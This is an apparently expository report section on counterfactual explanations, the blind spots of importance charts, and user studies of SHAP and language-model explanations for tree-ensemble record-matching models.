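An operator reviewing a single link often wants to know how much would have to change for the decision to be different, and may not need a chart for that. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) defines a counterfactual explanation as the closest feasible input that gets a different output. A feasible input obeys any rules the developer has set, such as keeping certain features fixed.

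Which flip is closest depends on how the developer measures distance. Lowering the Anas' name similarity from 0.95 to just under 0.85 would undo their link, and so would changing the date flag from 1 to 0. If distance is the sum of the changes, the name change is closer, at about 0.10 compared with 1 for the date change. If distance is the number of changed features, the two are tied.

To find an input that flips the decision of one small tree, a program can check every leaf. In an ensemble, it must find one leaf from each tree such that the leaves' boxes overlap and their combined score is on the other side of the threshold. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of trees. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Their proof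 turns a standard logic puzzle into an ensemble in which each tree represents one condition. The total score is positive only if all the conditions hold, so finding any input with a positive score solves the puzzle.

### Exact search by integer programming

Kantchelian and colleagues solved the problem in practice by writing it as a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be 0 or 1. General-purpose solvers can find the best solution to such a program without trying every combination.

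For the Anas, let d be 1 if the dates match and s be 1 if the name similarity is at least 0.85. Let L1, L2 and L3 be 1 for the leaf the changed pair reaches and 0 for the others. The solver minimises the distance (1 − d) + 0.10 × (1 − s) under these constraints:

- L1 + L2 = d and L3 = 1 − d, so the date determines whether the pair reaches one of the first two leaves.
- L1 ≤ s ≤ 1 − L2, so names decide between those two leaves.
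- 0.956 × L1 + 0.133 × L2 + 0.011 × L3 < 0.5, so the score falls below the threshold.

The best solution is d = 1 and s = 0, with a distance of 0.10. In an ensemble, each tree adds its own leaves and constraints, but all trees share the split variables. Further constraints keep splits on the same feature consistent, since a similarity below 0.85 must also be below 0.92.

Kantchelian and colleagues wanted to measure how easily an attacker could fool a classifier, for example by slightly altering a spam message. They tested models that distinguish handwritten twos from sixes. The tree ensembles were among the most accurate, but consistently needed the smallest changes to flip their decisions. The smallest change that flips a decision can therefore be too small for a person to notice. It shows where the boundary is, but not whether the changed feature is a good reason for the decision.

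They found the running times acceptable for common models, except for a boosted model of 1,000 trees trained to resist small changes. The solver had still not finished with that model after a day on a six-core machine.

*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) introduced OCEAN, a method that makes the search much faster. It needs only one yes-or-no branching variable for each level of each tree, instead of up to one for each split. A forest the size of MAMBA's, with 32 trees of up to ten levels, would need at most 320 of these variables instead of up to 32,736. On eight datasets, with forests of 100 trees and a depth of up to five, OCEAN took between 0.5 and 3 seconds per explanation on average.

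An exact search is worth the effort because a heuristic can miss the nearest flip by a wide margin. Parmentier and Vidal compared OCEAN with a heuristic that tries alternative paths in each tree. On six of the eight datasets, the heuristic's flips were between 1.4 and 31.7 times as far away as the nearest ones, and on the other two it found none. An operator relying on the heuristic might mistake a borderline link for a secure one.

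### Current methods

The fastest exact method now depends on how the ensemble combines its trees. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) uses constraint programming, which works directly with the intervals between split points. For forests of 100 trees that average their scores, as scikit-learn's do, this method's median time ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across ten datasets, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for OCEAN. Much of the difference was OCEAN's setup time. For forests that take a majority vote, a method based on Boolean logic was the fastest.

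These times are short enough for a reviewer who examines one pair at a time. For large numbers of pairs, *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) divides the feature space into labelled boxes once per model and builds an index that a program can search for the exact nearest box with a different decision. When an ensemble is too large for an exact answer, *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) gives a lower bound on the distance to a different decision. This bound may be enough for a reviewer, for example if it guarantees that no change smaller than 0.05 can undo a link.

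Many nearest flips are unlike any real case, because an ensemble's decisions are rather arbitrary where it had little training data. Parmentier and Vidal add an isolation forest, an outlier detector made of random trees that isolate unusual points after only a few splits. The solver accepts only flips that the detector classifies as normal. On credit card data, none of the unrestricted flips passed this test, and requiring plausibility raised the average distance from the original case from 0.03 to 0.56. In Khouna and colleagues' experiments, between 18 and 96 percent of unrestricted flips were plausible, depending on the dataset, and the requirement raised median solving times to between 9 and 43 seconds.

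### Flips that no edit can produce

Even a plausible flip may be impossible in record matching, because the solver changes comparison features directly, and people can change only the records from which those features are computed. The nearest flip for the Anas lowers the name similarity to just under 0.85, say 0.849. But no two eight-letter names have a Jaro-Winkler similarity of 0.849, because the formula can produce only certain values for strings of that length.

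Real edits also have uneven effects. One more wrong letter in MARTINES could give any of these results when compared with MARTINEZ:

| Second surname | Name similarity | Decision at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MARLINES | 0.88 | Match |
| MORTINES | 0.85 | Match, exactly on the split point |
| LARTINES | 0.83 | Non-match |

The last edit changes the Soundex code from M635 to L635. If blocking requires both records to have the same code, the model never scores the pair. The link would then disappear because of blocking, not for the reason given in the counterfactual.

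The mismatch is worse when a field has many comparators. In the forest with 13 interchangeable name comparators, undoing the Anas' link requires eight of them to fall below their split points. The nearest flip would lower eight by 0.10 each and leave the other five at 0.95, which no edit of a surname is likely to do. The number of comparators also affects which field the solver changes. The name change now adds up to 0.80, still less than the 1 for a date change. If each comparator had to fall by 0.15, the total would be 1.20 and the solver would change the date. Adding columns for a field can therefore make its flips look more distant, although the records haven't changed.

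Kantchelian and colleagues deliberately left out the step that turns raw data into features, but noted that extra constraints can represent dependencies between features. Parmentier and Vidal allow linear and logical rules, so a developer could require the edit distance to be 0 whenever the names match exactly. Such rules remove the most obvious contradictions, but it would be much harder to write rules for every combination of 13 similarity scores that two real strings could produce.

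### Copying values from real records

CERTA avoids the problem by changing the records and letting the matching model score them again. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Explanations for Entity Resolution Models*, present it as the first counterfactual method designed for record matching. (LEMON, which a later section covers, also alters the records themselves.)

To explain a match between two records, CERTA finds a support record, a third record from the same file as the first that doesn't match the second. It copies values from the support record into the first record, one field or combination of fields at a time, and checks which copies undo the match. For a non-match, it uses a support record that does match the second record. It repeats this with many support records and calculates how often changing each set of fields flips the decision. The explanation is the set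 that flips it most often, with as few fields as possible.

Suppose the file with Ana Martinez also contains Ana Moreno and Ana Martino, who both have different dates of birth. Neither matches Ana Martines. Copying either date into Ana Martinez's record lowers the score to 0.011 and undoes the match. Copying the surname Moreno lowers the name similarity to 0.675 and also undoes the match, but copying Martino does not, because its similarity to Martines is 0.92. Copying the date flips the decision in both cases and copying the surname in only one, so CERTA would report the date. The exact search chose the name because 0.10 is less than 1. CERTA doesn't have to compare the sizes of name and date changes in this way, but its answer depends on which support records it uses.

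The number of combinations is manageable because CERTA works with fields. Six name and date fields give 63 combinations for each support record, no matter how many comparison features the model computes from them.

In one of Teofili and colleagues' examples, a model gave two listings for the same Sony home theatre system a match score of 0.01. DiCE, a general-purpose counterfactual method, replaced one product name with that of a washer and dryer and the other with that of a Canon printer, which raised the score only to 0.34. CERTA replaced one description with that of a Denon CD changer, which raised the score to 0.54, enough for a match.

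CERTA's change flipped the model's decision, but the altered record describes a product that doesn't exist, even though each copied value is real. The flip is still useful because a wrong description turned a missed match into a correct one, which suggests a problem with how the model uses descriptions.

The result can also depend on which of the two records changes. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues' *CERTEM* (2022), a demonstration of the method, includes two beer listings with a match score of 0.02. Changing the beer's name in one listing raised the score to 0.58, but changing it in the other raised it only to 0.49, just short of a match.

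Teofili and colleagues tested CERTA on three deep-learning matchers, not on tree ensembles. It should work with a tree ensemble, since it needs only the model's output, but the developer would have to recompute the comparison features after every copy and decide what to do with altered pairs that blocking would have excluded. CERTA also replaces whole values, so it can't show whether one more typing error would undo a link. To find that out, an operator would need a tool for editing the record and rescoring the pair.

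## Which matching errors do these charts leave out?

A chart can correctly describe what a model computes and still not show why a link is wrong or missing. The error may come from the rules that choose candidate pairs, the training labels, or new records that differ from the old ones. A developer can also deliberately build a model whose explanations mislead.

### Pairs the model never scores

The ten blocks in Gross and Mueller-Smith's criminal justice data kept 95.2 percent of the true matches and lost the other 32,211. The counts in their December 2020 draft imply that the forest then rejected about 29,500 of the true matches it scored in the held-out pairs. Linking records through a third record seems to have recovered about 3,200 of the matches lost to blocking. Blocking therefore caused about half of all the missed matches, and no chart built from scored pairs includes the matches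 lost to blocking.

If blocking in the example had lost matches at the same rate, another 5 true matches would never have reached the tree. Recall at a threshold of 0.5 would be 86/105 = 0.82 instead of 0.86, but every importance score and threshold curve would look the same.

All ten blocks require at least one name to sound alike in both records, so they would miss an Elizabeth Jones who later appears as Liz Smith, even if the dates of birth match. Using several blocks still helps a great deal, since the best single block kept only 82.1 percent of the true matches.

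MAMBA's name filter removes 99.5 percent of potential pairs, but this figure doesn't show how many of those pairs are true matches. In *Evaluating Blocking Biases in Entity Matching*, Moslemi, Balamurugan and Milani (2024) distinguish the reduction ratio, which is the share of all pairs that blocking removes, from pair completeness, which is the share of true matches that it keeps. Gross and Mueller-Smith's blocks have a reduction ratio above 99.999 percent and a pair completeness of 95.2 percent.

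MAMBA drops a pair if its business names score below 0.3 on three-character q-grams, or below 0.4 in statewide and national searches. Cuffe and Goldschlag chose 0.3 because it was the average score of non-matches in their training data. They argue that this avoids losing true matches, but the average for non-matches doesn't show how many true matches score below it. One of their made-up examples of a possible match pairs MOES TAVERN with FLAMIN MOES, at what looks like the same address. Each name has nine q-grams and they share two, which gives a score of 0.22, so the filter would remove the pair.

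The order of MAMBA's blocks can also cause it to miss a match. If MAMBA falsely links a record within a postcode, it drops that record from the wider searches, so the model never scores the correct pair elsewhere in the state.

These losses can be larger for some groups than for others. Moslemi and colleagues tested eight blocking methods on seven benchmark datasets. In product listings from Amazon and Google, one method's pair completeness differed by 18.15 percentage points between Microsoft products and the rest. With a hypothetical perfect matcher after blocking, the gap in recall was 18.16 points. The two gaps are nearly equal because a perfect matcher finds exactly the matches that blocking keeps, which also means that a better model can't close the gap.

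A high overall figure doesn't rule out such a gap. On music data, the method with the best pair completeness, 97.7 percent, still had a gap of 7.5 points. The counts imply that it lost only three matches, all among the 40 involving dance music. Most groups in these tests were categories of products or publications, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about people.

True matches are too rare among unscored pairs to find by checking a random sample. In the Texas data, only about one such pair in 62 million was a true match. A developer with verified identifiers can instead take all pairs of records that share one and count how many remain after blocking for each group. Without identifiers, the developer can draw a sample of records, search for their matches under much looser rules, and have people check the results.

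### Features that never vary in training

Suppose blocking requires the same date of birth, and the example tree trains only on the 120 pairs that pass. Date-of-birth agreement (D) is "yes" for all of them, so the tree can't split on it. Impurity importance, permutation importance and SHAP all assign D zero importance and attribute everything to name similarity (N), even though the system can't link two records unless their dates of birth match.

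A manager who took the chart at face value might ask the developer to drop the date requirement. The tree would then link all 590 pairs with similar names, of which only 94 are true matches, and precision would fall from 0.956 to 0.16.

Milder restrictions distort the chart less, but they are harder to notice. If the training data contained all 120 pairs with the same date and a representative tenth of the others, D's impurity importance would be 0.65 instead of 0.79. MAMBA has a similar limitation. Its training pairs exclude any with a similarity below 0.5 on name or address, so its importance scores describe how the forest tells fairly similar businesses apart.

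A developer can have good reasons to change the mix of training pairs. Gross and Mueller-Smith trained forests on sets of 5,000 pairs with different shares of borderline pairs. Adding more borderline pairs improved precision substantially and reduced recall only slightly, and forests trained on the best mixes did nearly as well as those trained on 25,000 randomly drawn pairs. But forests trained only on borderline pairs had worse precision and recall than forests trained on the ordinary mix.

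A developer can find restricted ranges by comparing each feature's values in the training pairs with its values in a random sample of pairs taken before blocking. If a feature has only one value in training, the chart should list it as a blocking requirement instead of showing it with a zero-length bar.

### Labels that repeat the reviewers' habits

A tree chooses the splits that best separate the labels, even if the labels are wrong. Suppose the reviewers in the example reject every pair with dissimilar names. This habit mislabels only 6 of the 1,000 pairs, but it raises the importance of N from 0.21 to 0.28. A reader of the chart could mistake the effect of the reviewers' habit for evidence about which field identifies people.

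The threshold chart would look better, because recall at 0.5 measured against the reviewers' labels would be 86/94 = 0.91, although the true figure would still be 0.86. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would no longer recover the 4 true matches with the same date and dissimilar names, because such pairs would now score 0 instead of 0.133. Testing on held-out pairs wouldn't reveal the problem if the same reviewers had labelled them.

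In Gross and Mueller-Smith's study, three research assistants independently judged each of 5,000 pairs, and the majority decided. They were told to declare a match only when confident. They found 92 percent of the true matches, and 4 percent of the 161 matches they declared were wrong. These rates imply only about 20 wrong labels, roughly 13 missed matches and 6 false ones. The assistants tended to favour names over dates of birth, which caused errors of both kinds.

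The table compares a forest trained on these labels with one trained on fingerprint labels for the same 5,000 pairs:

| Group | Recall, human labels | Recall, fingerprint labels | Precision, human labels | Precision, fingerprint labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| White | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Black | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Hispanic | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
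| Men | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Women | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

With human labels, recall was 7 points lower for Hispanic people than for White people, but the gap was only 1 point with fingerprint labels. However, switching to fingerprint labels lowered precision for women by 12 points and left F1 for women at 0.84. Forests trained on so few pairs vary a lot from sample to sample, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

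A second team of reviewers might share the first team's habits, so the best check is to compare a sample of labels with a verified identifier. Even fingerprint matching makes errors. Gross and Mueller-Smith cite rates of about 0.1 percent for the best automated systems, and their records go back to the 1970s. The true matches that their blocking lost had very different names and dates. They suspect that some are aliases and others are mistakes in entering the fingerprint data. Any such mistakes would mean that blocking lost fewer real matches than the 95.2 percent suggests.

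### New sources and missing values

A model's importance chart stays the same after training, but the records the model scores may change. Suppose a new agency leaves half of its dates of birth blank, and the program treats a blank as a different date. The example tree would lose half of its correct links, and recall would fall from 0.86 to 0.43.

A SHAP chart for one of the affected pairs would accurately reflect the model but still mislead an operator. A pair with similar names and a blank date of birth scores 0.011, and date of birth gets a path-dependent SHAP value of −0.101. The chart is identical for a pair with two different dates, so an operator would probably read the missing date as evidence against a match.

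Gross and Mueller-Smith measured how much partial dates can worsen matching. When they trained a forest without the features for day and month of birth, precision fell from 0.93 to 0.82 and recall from 0.88 to 0.82. A model trained on full dates could do worse if they suddenly became incomplete, because it would not have been trained to match without the missing information.

They also tested the matching model, without labels, on 330,756 people who were in prison in nine other states on 1 July 2017. Nobody can be in two prisons on the same day, so every link had to be false. The model linked 2,001 of 463,969 candidate pairs, or 0.4 percent. The low rate is encouraging, but the test can't detect missed matches.

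A developer can routinely track the share of missing values, the distribution of scores and the number of links for each source. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen. People need to check a fresh sample of links to find that out, and they need verified identifiers or a wider search to estimate missed matches.

### Errors concentrated in one group

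A feature can be useful overall and still mislead a model on some records. Shahbazi, Danevski and colleagues (2023), in *Through the Fairness Lens*, found an example when they tested 13 matchers. A support vector machine that matched publications relied heavily on titles, because different papers usually have different titles. But two of the venues often print editorials under the same title, and the model matched two pieces titled "guest editorial" that had different authors and years. The training data had too few such cases to correct this error.

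Trees can make the same mistake, since training also picks splits that reduce the total error, and a small group contributes little to the total. If an agency enters 1 January for everyone who doesn't know their birthday, a shared date of birth would be weak evidence that two of these people's records belong to the same person, but the global chart would still rank date of birth first.

Shahbazi and colleagues also matched computer scientists at universities in China and Germany, after adding random typing errors to the names. A decision tree had a precision of 0.89 for the Chinese group and 0.98 for the German group. A random forest had nearly equal precision for the two groups, at 0.98 and 0.99, but its recall was 0.96 for the Chinese group and 0.89 for the German group.

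The gap in the tree's precision may come mostly from how the researchers built the data. They removed 80 percent of the non-matching pairs that involved someone in Germany, to make the Chinese group a larger share of the data. If they also removed these pairs from the test set, as their description suggests, restoring them would multiply the German group's false links by about five and lower its precision to about 0.91. Restoring them wouldn't change the gap in the forest's recall, because recall depends only on the true matches.

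In a test with a simulated no-fly list, the tree-based matchers made no errors for Black or White passengers, while several neural networks made more false links for Black passengers. That result favours trees, but the test used random typing errors, and real records also contain aliases, changed surnames and missing fields.

These errors can also affect later research. Ben-David, West and Slawski warn in *A Novel Methodology for Improving Applications of Modern Predictive Modeling Techniques* that false links can distort the importance scores of new models trained on the linked data.

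The direct check is to measure precision and recall separately for each group. Shahbazi and colleagues found that these two measures revealed the most unfairness in their tests. Accuracy is much less useful because most pairs are non-matches.

A subgroup test can also miss errors in pairs outside the groups it reports. The recall of Gross and Mueller-Smith's main forest was 0.93 for White people, 0.91 for Black people and 0.93 for Hispanic people, but only 0.89 overall, so recall must have been below 0.89 for pairs outside these groups. In many of those pairs, the two records probably disagree about race or ethnicity, so a subgroup test should report such pairs separately.

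## Do these explanations help non-expert operators decide better?

Researchers judge explanations by at least four outcomes: whether people understand the model, how much trust or confidence they report, how long they take to decide, and whether their decisions are correct. An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others. An operator might know that a different surname would undo the link between the two Anas, feel confident about the link, accept it within seconds, and still merge the records of two different women.

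To measure what a chart adds, an experiment needs a comparison group that sees the records and the match score but no chart. If the comparison group sees only the records, the score alone may explain why operators with both a score and a chart do better.

### Laypeople and a matching model

*LEMON* (Barlaug, 2021) reports the most relevant test of understanding in record matching. LEMON is a version of LIME, a general method that randomly removes parts of an input, rescores what is left, and fits a simple linear model to the results. A chart shows the model's coefficients as bars.

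LIME has trouble with non-matches. If two records already score close to 0, removing words from them hardly changes the score, so all the bars are short. LEMON therefore also tests what would happen if the records had more in common:

1. It holds one record fixed and alters the other's words at random. It deletes some and copies others into the fixed record, trying several positions and keeping the one with the highest match score.
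2. It scores the altered pairs with the matching model and fits a linear model, giving the most weight to pairs with the fewest alterations.
3. It keeps the five most useful words. A coloured bar shows how much the score would fall without the word, and a grey bar shows how much more the word could add if the other record matched it.
4. If the bars are too small to explain how the decision could flip, it groups the words in twos, then fours, and so on.
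5. It swaps the two records and repeats the process.

Suppose two records, one for Ana Martinez and one for Ana Moreno, have the same date of birth. The example tree gives the pair a score of 0.133. Deleting either surname leaves the score unchanged, so LIME would draw no bar for either one. Copying MARTINEZ in front of MORENO raises the name similarity from 0.675 to 0.91 and the score to 0.956. LEMON would draw a long grey bar, from which the operator can see that the surname prevents the link. Like CERTA, LEMON changes the records rather than the comparison features, so people can see what the change means.

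Barlaug recruited laypeople online and showed LIME explanations to 50 of them and LEMON explanations to another 50. Each person saw one match and one non-match from each of 13 datasets, and suggested the smallest change they thought would reverse the model's decision. Barlaug tested each suggestion on the model. For matches, 54 percent of suggestions reversed the decision with LIME and 64 percent with LEMON. For non-matches, the figures were 15 and 49 percent.

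The improvement for non-matches is large, although half of the suggestions still failed. Results varied a lot between datasets. On one set of product listings, success with non-matches rose from 14 to 73 percent. On long company descriptions, only 29 percent of suggestions for matches worked, even with LEMON.

The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how well participants would have done by just comparing the records. Participants also didn't have to spot wrong matches, and they could know how to flip a decision without knowing whether it was correct.

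These people also didn't see a tree ensemble, because their matching model was BERT-Mini, a small language model. Barlaug tested LEMON on a random forest, but with simulated users, which are programs that follow the bars mechanically. The score, from 0 to 1, combines how often an explanation suggests a way to flip the model's decision with how often that flip works. LEMON averaged 0.98 for the forest's matches and 0.73 for its non-matches. It scored only 0.12 for non-matches in one tidy set of publications, because the forest's predictions were so confident that many fields had to change at once.

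Results from simulated users may overstate how well real users perform. On BERT-Mini's matches, simulated users scored 0.94 with LEMON, while real users succeeded 64 percent of the time. The two measures differ slightly, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Matching tools without a test on operators

The ExplainER tool, which Ebaid, Thirumuruganathan and colleagues present in *EXPLAINER*, is closer to the systems in this report because they demonstrate it on a random forest. It combines several existing methods in one interface. Users can see feature importance, a list of if-then rules that approximates the forest, explanations of single pairs, and a small set of typical explanations. They can also compare two models on the pairs where the models disagree.

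Ebaid and colleagues used their tool to find errors in a standard benchmark of publications. One pair of records had the same title, "XPath processing in a nutshell", and the same year and journal, but each listed a different first author followed by "et al". The benchmark labelled the pair a non-match, and the forest correctly called it a match. Explanations can help developers find bad labels like this one. Ebaid and colleagues designed the tool for non-experts as well as experts, but the demonstration didn't test whether operators could find such errors.

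In *Explaining Entity Matching Models with CREW*, Benassi, Contalbo and colleagues (2025) argue that charts with one bar per word are too long, while charts with one bar per field hide differences within a field. To make explanations easier to read, CREW groups words that have similar meanings, come from the same field and push the score in the same direction. It then uses LIME to give each group one bar.

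To test whether the explanations were understandable, Benassi and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to choose between pairs of them. CREW won about 450 comparisons per dataset on average, compared with about 370 for LIME. The researchers refer to their earlier paper for a further assessment against human-defined properties. A language model's preference is weak evidence of what operators understand, particularly because it had been instructed which qualities to reward. The matching models were also language models, not tree ensembles.

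*Landmark Explanation* (Baraldi, Del Buono and colleagues, 2022) likewise measured how "interesting" its explanations were to users without asking any users. It counted an explanation as interesting if changing the highlighted words flipped the model's decision. This is a reasonable test of faithfulness, but it gives little evidence of whether a reader would notice those words or draw the right conclusion from them.

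### Does a SHAP chart help people check alerts?

The best evidence on decisions comes from alert and fraud review, where people check cases that a tree model has scored. This work resembles clerical review, except that the reviewer looks at one person or payment instead of a pair of records.

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) reports two experiments with 159 participants, mainly students. In the first, a random forest used five census features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The 102 participants judged whether the forest was right about ten people it had classified as high earners. They saw each case twice, first with the features and the score, and then with a TreeSHAP chart as well.

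Accuracy was 59 percent without the chart and 61 percent with it. A statistical test ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points. The design favoured the chart, because participants had a second look at each case. In a separate set of cases, participants reported almost the same mental effort with and without charts.

The second experiment had 57 participants and used a forest with 13 features to predict whether pupils would pass mathematics. Again the charts made no significant difference to accuracy or effort, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The data on speed were inconclusive.

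The charts did affect how participants reasoned. For one pupil, 2 of 20 participants without a chart mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of 29 who saw a chart with a large bar for it. So a chart can draw attention to a feature without leading to better decisions. Most of these participants were studying computing or data science, and operators without that background would probably find the charts harder to understand.

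### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

Two later experiments tested professionals on their own work. Both used a random forest that an online retailer relied on to detect fraud. The system approves low-scoring payments, rejects high-scoring ones, and sends those in between to human analysts. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three analysts payments from this middle band. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and a more realistic design.

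| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Data, score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

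In the 2021 experiment, the score made analysts faster but much less accurate, and adding the TreeSHAP chart seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy. But the gain of 8.7 points over the score alone was not statistically significant, since samples of 200 and 300 payments give a margin of error of about 9 points. Analysts with the chart still did slightly worse than analysts with only the payment data. The stages always came in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

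Half of the payments in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with about 15 percent in the analysts' normal work. Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the normal share, used 500 payments per group, and let analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague, as they can in practice.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also measured lost revenue, because accuracy is a poor guide when fraud is rare. Approving every payment would be about 85 percent accurate, better than any group in the table. But they counted a missed fraud as costing three times the value of the payment, and a blocked genuine customer as costing 0.8 times that value. If all payments had the same value, approving everything would lose about 13 percent of the possible revenue, more than any group lost. Accuracy misleads in the same way when most candidate pairs are non-matches.

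In this more realistic setting, the score saved analysts 28 seconds per payment without significantly changing the revenue lost. Adding the TreeSHAP chart made them 16 seconds slower than with the score alone and didn't significantly improve any measure of their decisions. LIME and TreeInterpreter, another method for explaining trees, didn't significantly improve their decisions either.

Explanations made of random features did about as well as the real ones. Some of the difference in speed may be due to the order in which analysts saw the explanations. TreeSHAP came first and the random features came towards the end, when analysts may have learned to ignore that part of the screen.

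The real explanations made analysts feel better informed. They rated their information as high quality for 54 percent of payments with the score alone and 64 percent with TreeSHAP. They said they were sure of 24 percent of their decisions with the score alone, 27 percent with TreeSHAP and 36 percent with LIME, although the rise for TreeSHAP was not significant. They rated random and irrelevant explanations much lower, so they could evidently tell good explanations from bad ones, but this made no measurable difference to their decisions.

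Three analysts are a small sample, regardless of how many payments they review, and results might differ with less experienced staff or a different screen. But these two experiments come closest to an operator's job, and only the less realistic one shows any sign that charts improve accuracy.

### Why a faithful chart may not help

A chart can improve a decision only if it gives operators useful information they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) tests this idea on data from two earlier experiments. It finds that explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive texts in one experiment. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations helped little because they added almost nothing to what people could see for themselves.

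Record matching often looks more like the second case. The operator can already see both people's names and dates of birth, and a SHAP chart mainly shows how the model weighed them. As in the Anas' leaf, true and false matches can have identical charts. A chart might still help if records have dozens of fields, or if it shows that the model relied on something absurd.

Explanations can also make people more likely to accept a model's recommendations, even when the recommendations are wrong. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues that found this effect among more than 1,500 participants, some of whom saw an explanation with each recommendation.

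Accepting more links can look like an improvement if most of them are correct. Suppose an operator checks the example tree's 90 links and rejects 2 of the 4 false ones and 6 true ones. The operator is right about 82. If a chart halves both kinds of rejection, the operator is right about 84, but 3 false links get through instead of 2. An organisation that uses review to catch false links would be worse off despite the higher accuracy. A test of explanations should therefore report both operators' overall accuracy and the share of false links they catch.

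### Charts rewritten as text

Many people find SHAP charts hard to read, so developers have started using language models to turn them into text, which people tend to like. For example, a model could summarise the Anas' chart as "The records match mainly because the dates of birth are identical, and the similar surnames add a little".

In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), laypeople and doctors rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they had understood a model's reasoning. Laypeople averaged 1.6 with a SHAP chart alone, 3.0 with generic text added, and 3.8 with text written for their background. Doctors averaged 3.0 with the chart alone and 4.0 with either kind of text. These self-ratings don't test whether people actually understood the model.

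Non-experts in *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning* (2026) also rated short data stories above SHAP plots for accessibility and usefulness. They preferred the plots for protecting details of the model, probably because the stories seemed to contain more detailed data. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) gave ten novices and ten experts tools for permutation importance, partial dependence and SHAP. It aimed to measure usability and satisfaction, which again leaves open whether people would make better decisions.

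The most informative recent experiment measured people's decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online. Each person judged 20 cases, deciding either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw the facts of the case and a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70 percent of the time. Three of the four groups also saw GPT-4o's written justification for its prediction, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

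None of the texts significantly changed accuracy. With 80 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a change of five or six percentage points, but it could have missed a smaller one. The texts did make people follow the predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive texts also slowed people down and made it harder for them to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

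In this experiment, GPT-4o made the prediction and then generated a text to justify it, so the reasons in the text may not reflect how it reached the prediction. The texts did not summarize SHAP values, and a text that accurately describes a tree ensemble's SHAP values might work better.

Marusich and colleagues describe XAIStories, a system by Martens and colleagues (2025) that turns SHAP values and counterfactuals into stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the original explanations in 93 percent of cases for SHAP and 90 percent for counterfactuals. The SHAP stories also tended to greatly improve users' measured understanding of the model's reasoning, but they didn't change how often users' decisions agreed with the model's.

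Another system, Explingo, uses one language model to describe SHAP values in prose and a second to grade the text for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. According to Marusich and colleagues, the texts did especially well on accuracy and completeness. The grading is useful because a fluent text can misstate a chart, but even an accurate text gives an operator no more information than the chart does.

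The experiments of 2025 and 2026 give good reason to expect that text will make explanations easier to follow, but little reason to expect that it will lead to more correct decisions. Marusich and colleagues report that earlier research on charts also typically found no improvement in decisions. In their own earlier work, however, people made better decisions when they were told how uncertain a prediction was than when they saw the prediction alone. For a matching model, the equivalent might be to tell the operator that 4 of the 90 training pairs like this one were false matches.

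### Which misreadings have researchers observed?

People trained in machine learning can still misread these charts. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use explanation tools on a model of people's incomes. Five used SHAP with a boosted tree model, and the other six used a type of model that people can read directly. All 11 had a tutorial.

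Kaur and colleagues had hidden several problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a careless program might do with missing values. Only 4 of the 11 noticed the resulting spike in the model's predictions. Two columns also contained the same information on education, which split its importance between them, and 3 of the 11 spotted this. In matching, a dozen near-identical name comparators can split importance in the same way.

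Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much, partly because the tools were publicly available. Participants leaned towards deploying a model even when they noticed something suspicious, and even when the explanations were deliberately nonsensical. More experienced data scientists did this less.

The table separates misreadings that researchers have seen from others that are plausible but that these studies did not test.

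| Misreading | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A chart from a well-known tool shows that the model is sound | Observed | Data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study trusted the tools too readily |
| A short bar means that the information hardly matters | Observed in part | Most data scientists missed that duplicate columns had split the importance of education |
| An explanation that sounds sensible confirms the prediction | Observed | Students in Weerts and colleagues' study treated intuitive charts as evidence that the forest was right |
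| A reader can correct the score by discounting a bar that looks wrong | Observed | The same students adjusted scores in this way |
| A match score is the probability of a match | Plausible | The students relied heavily on the score, but nobody tested how they interpreted it |
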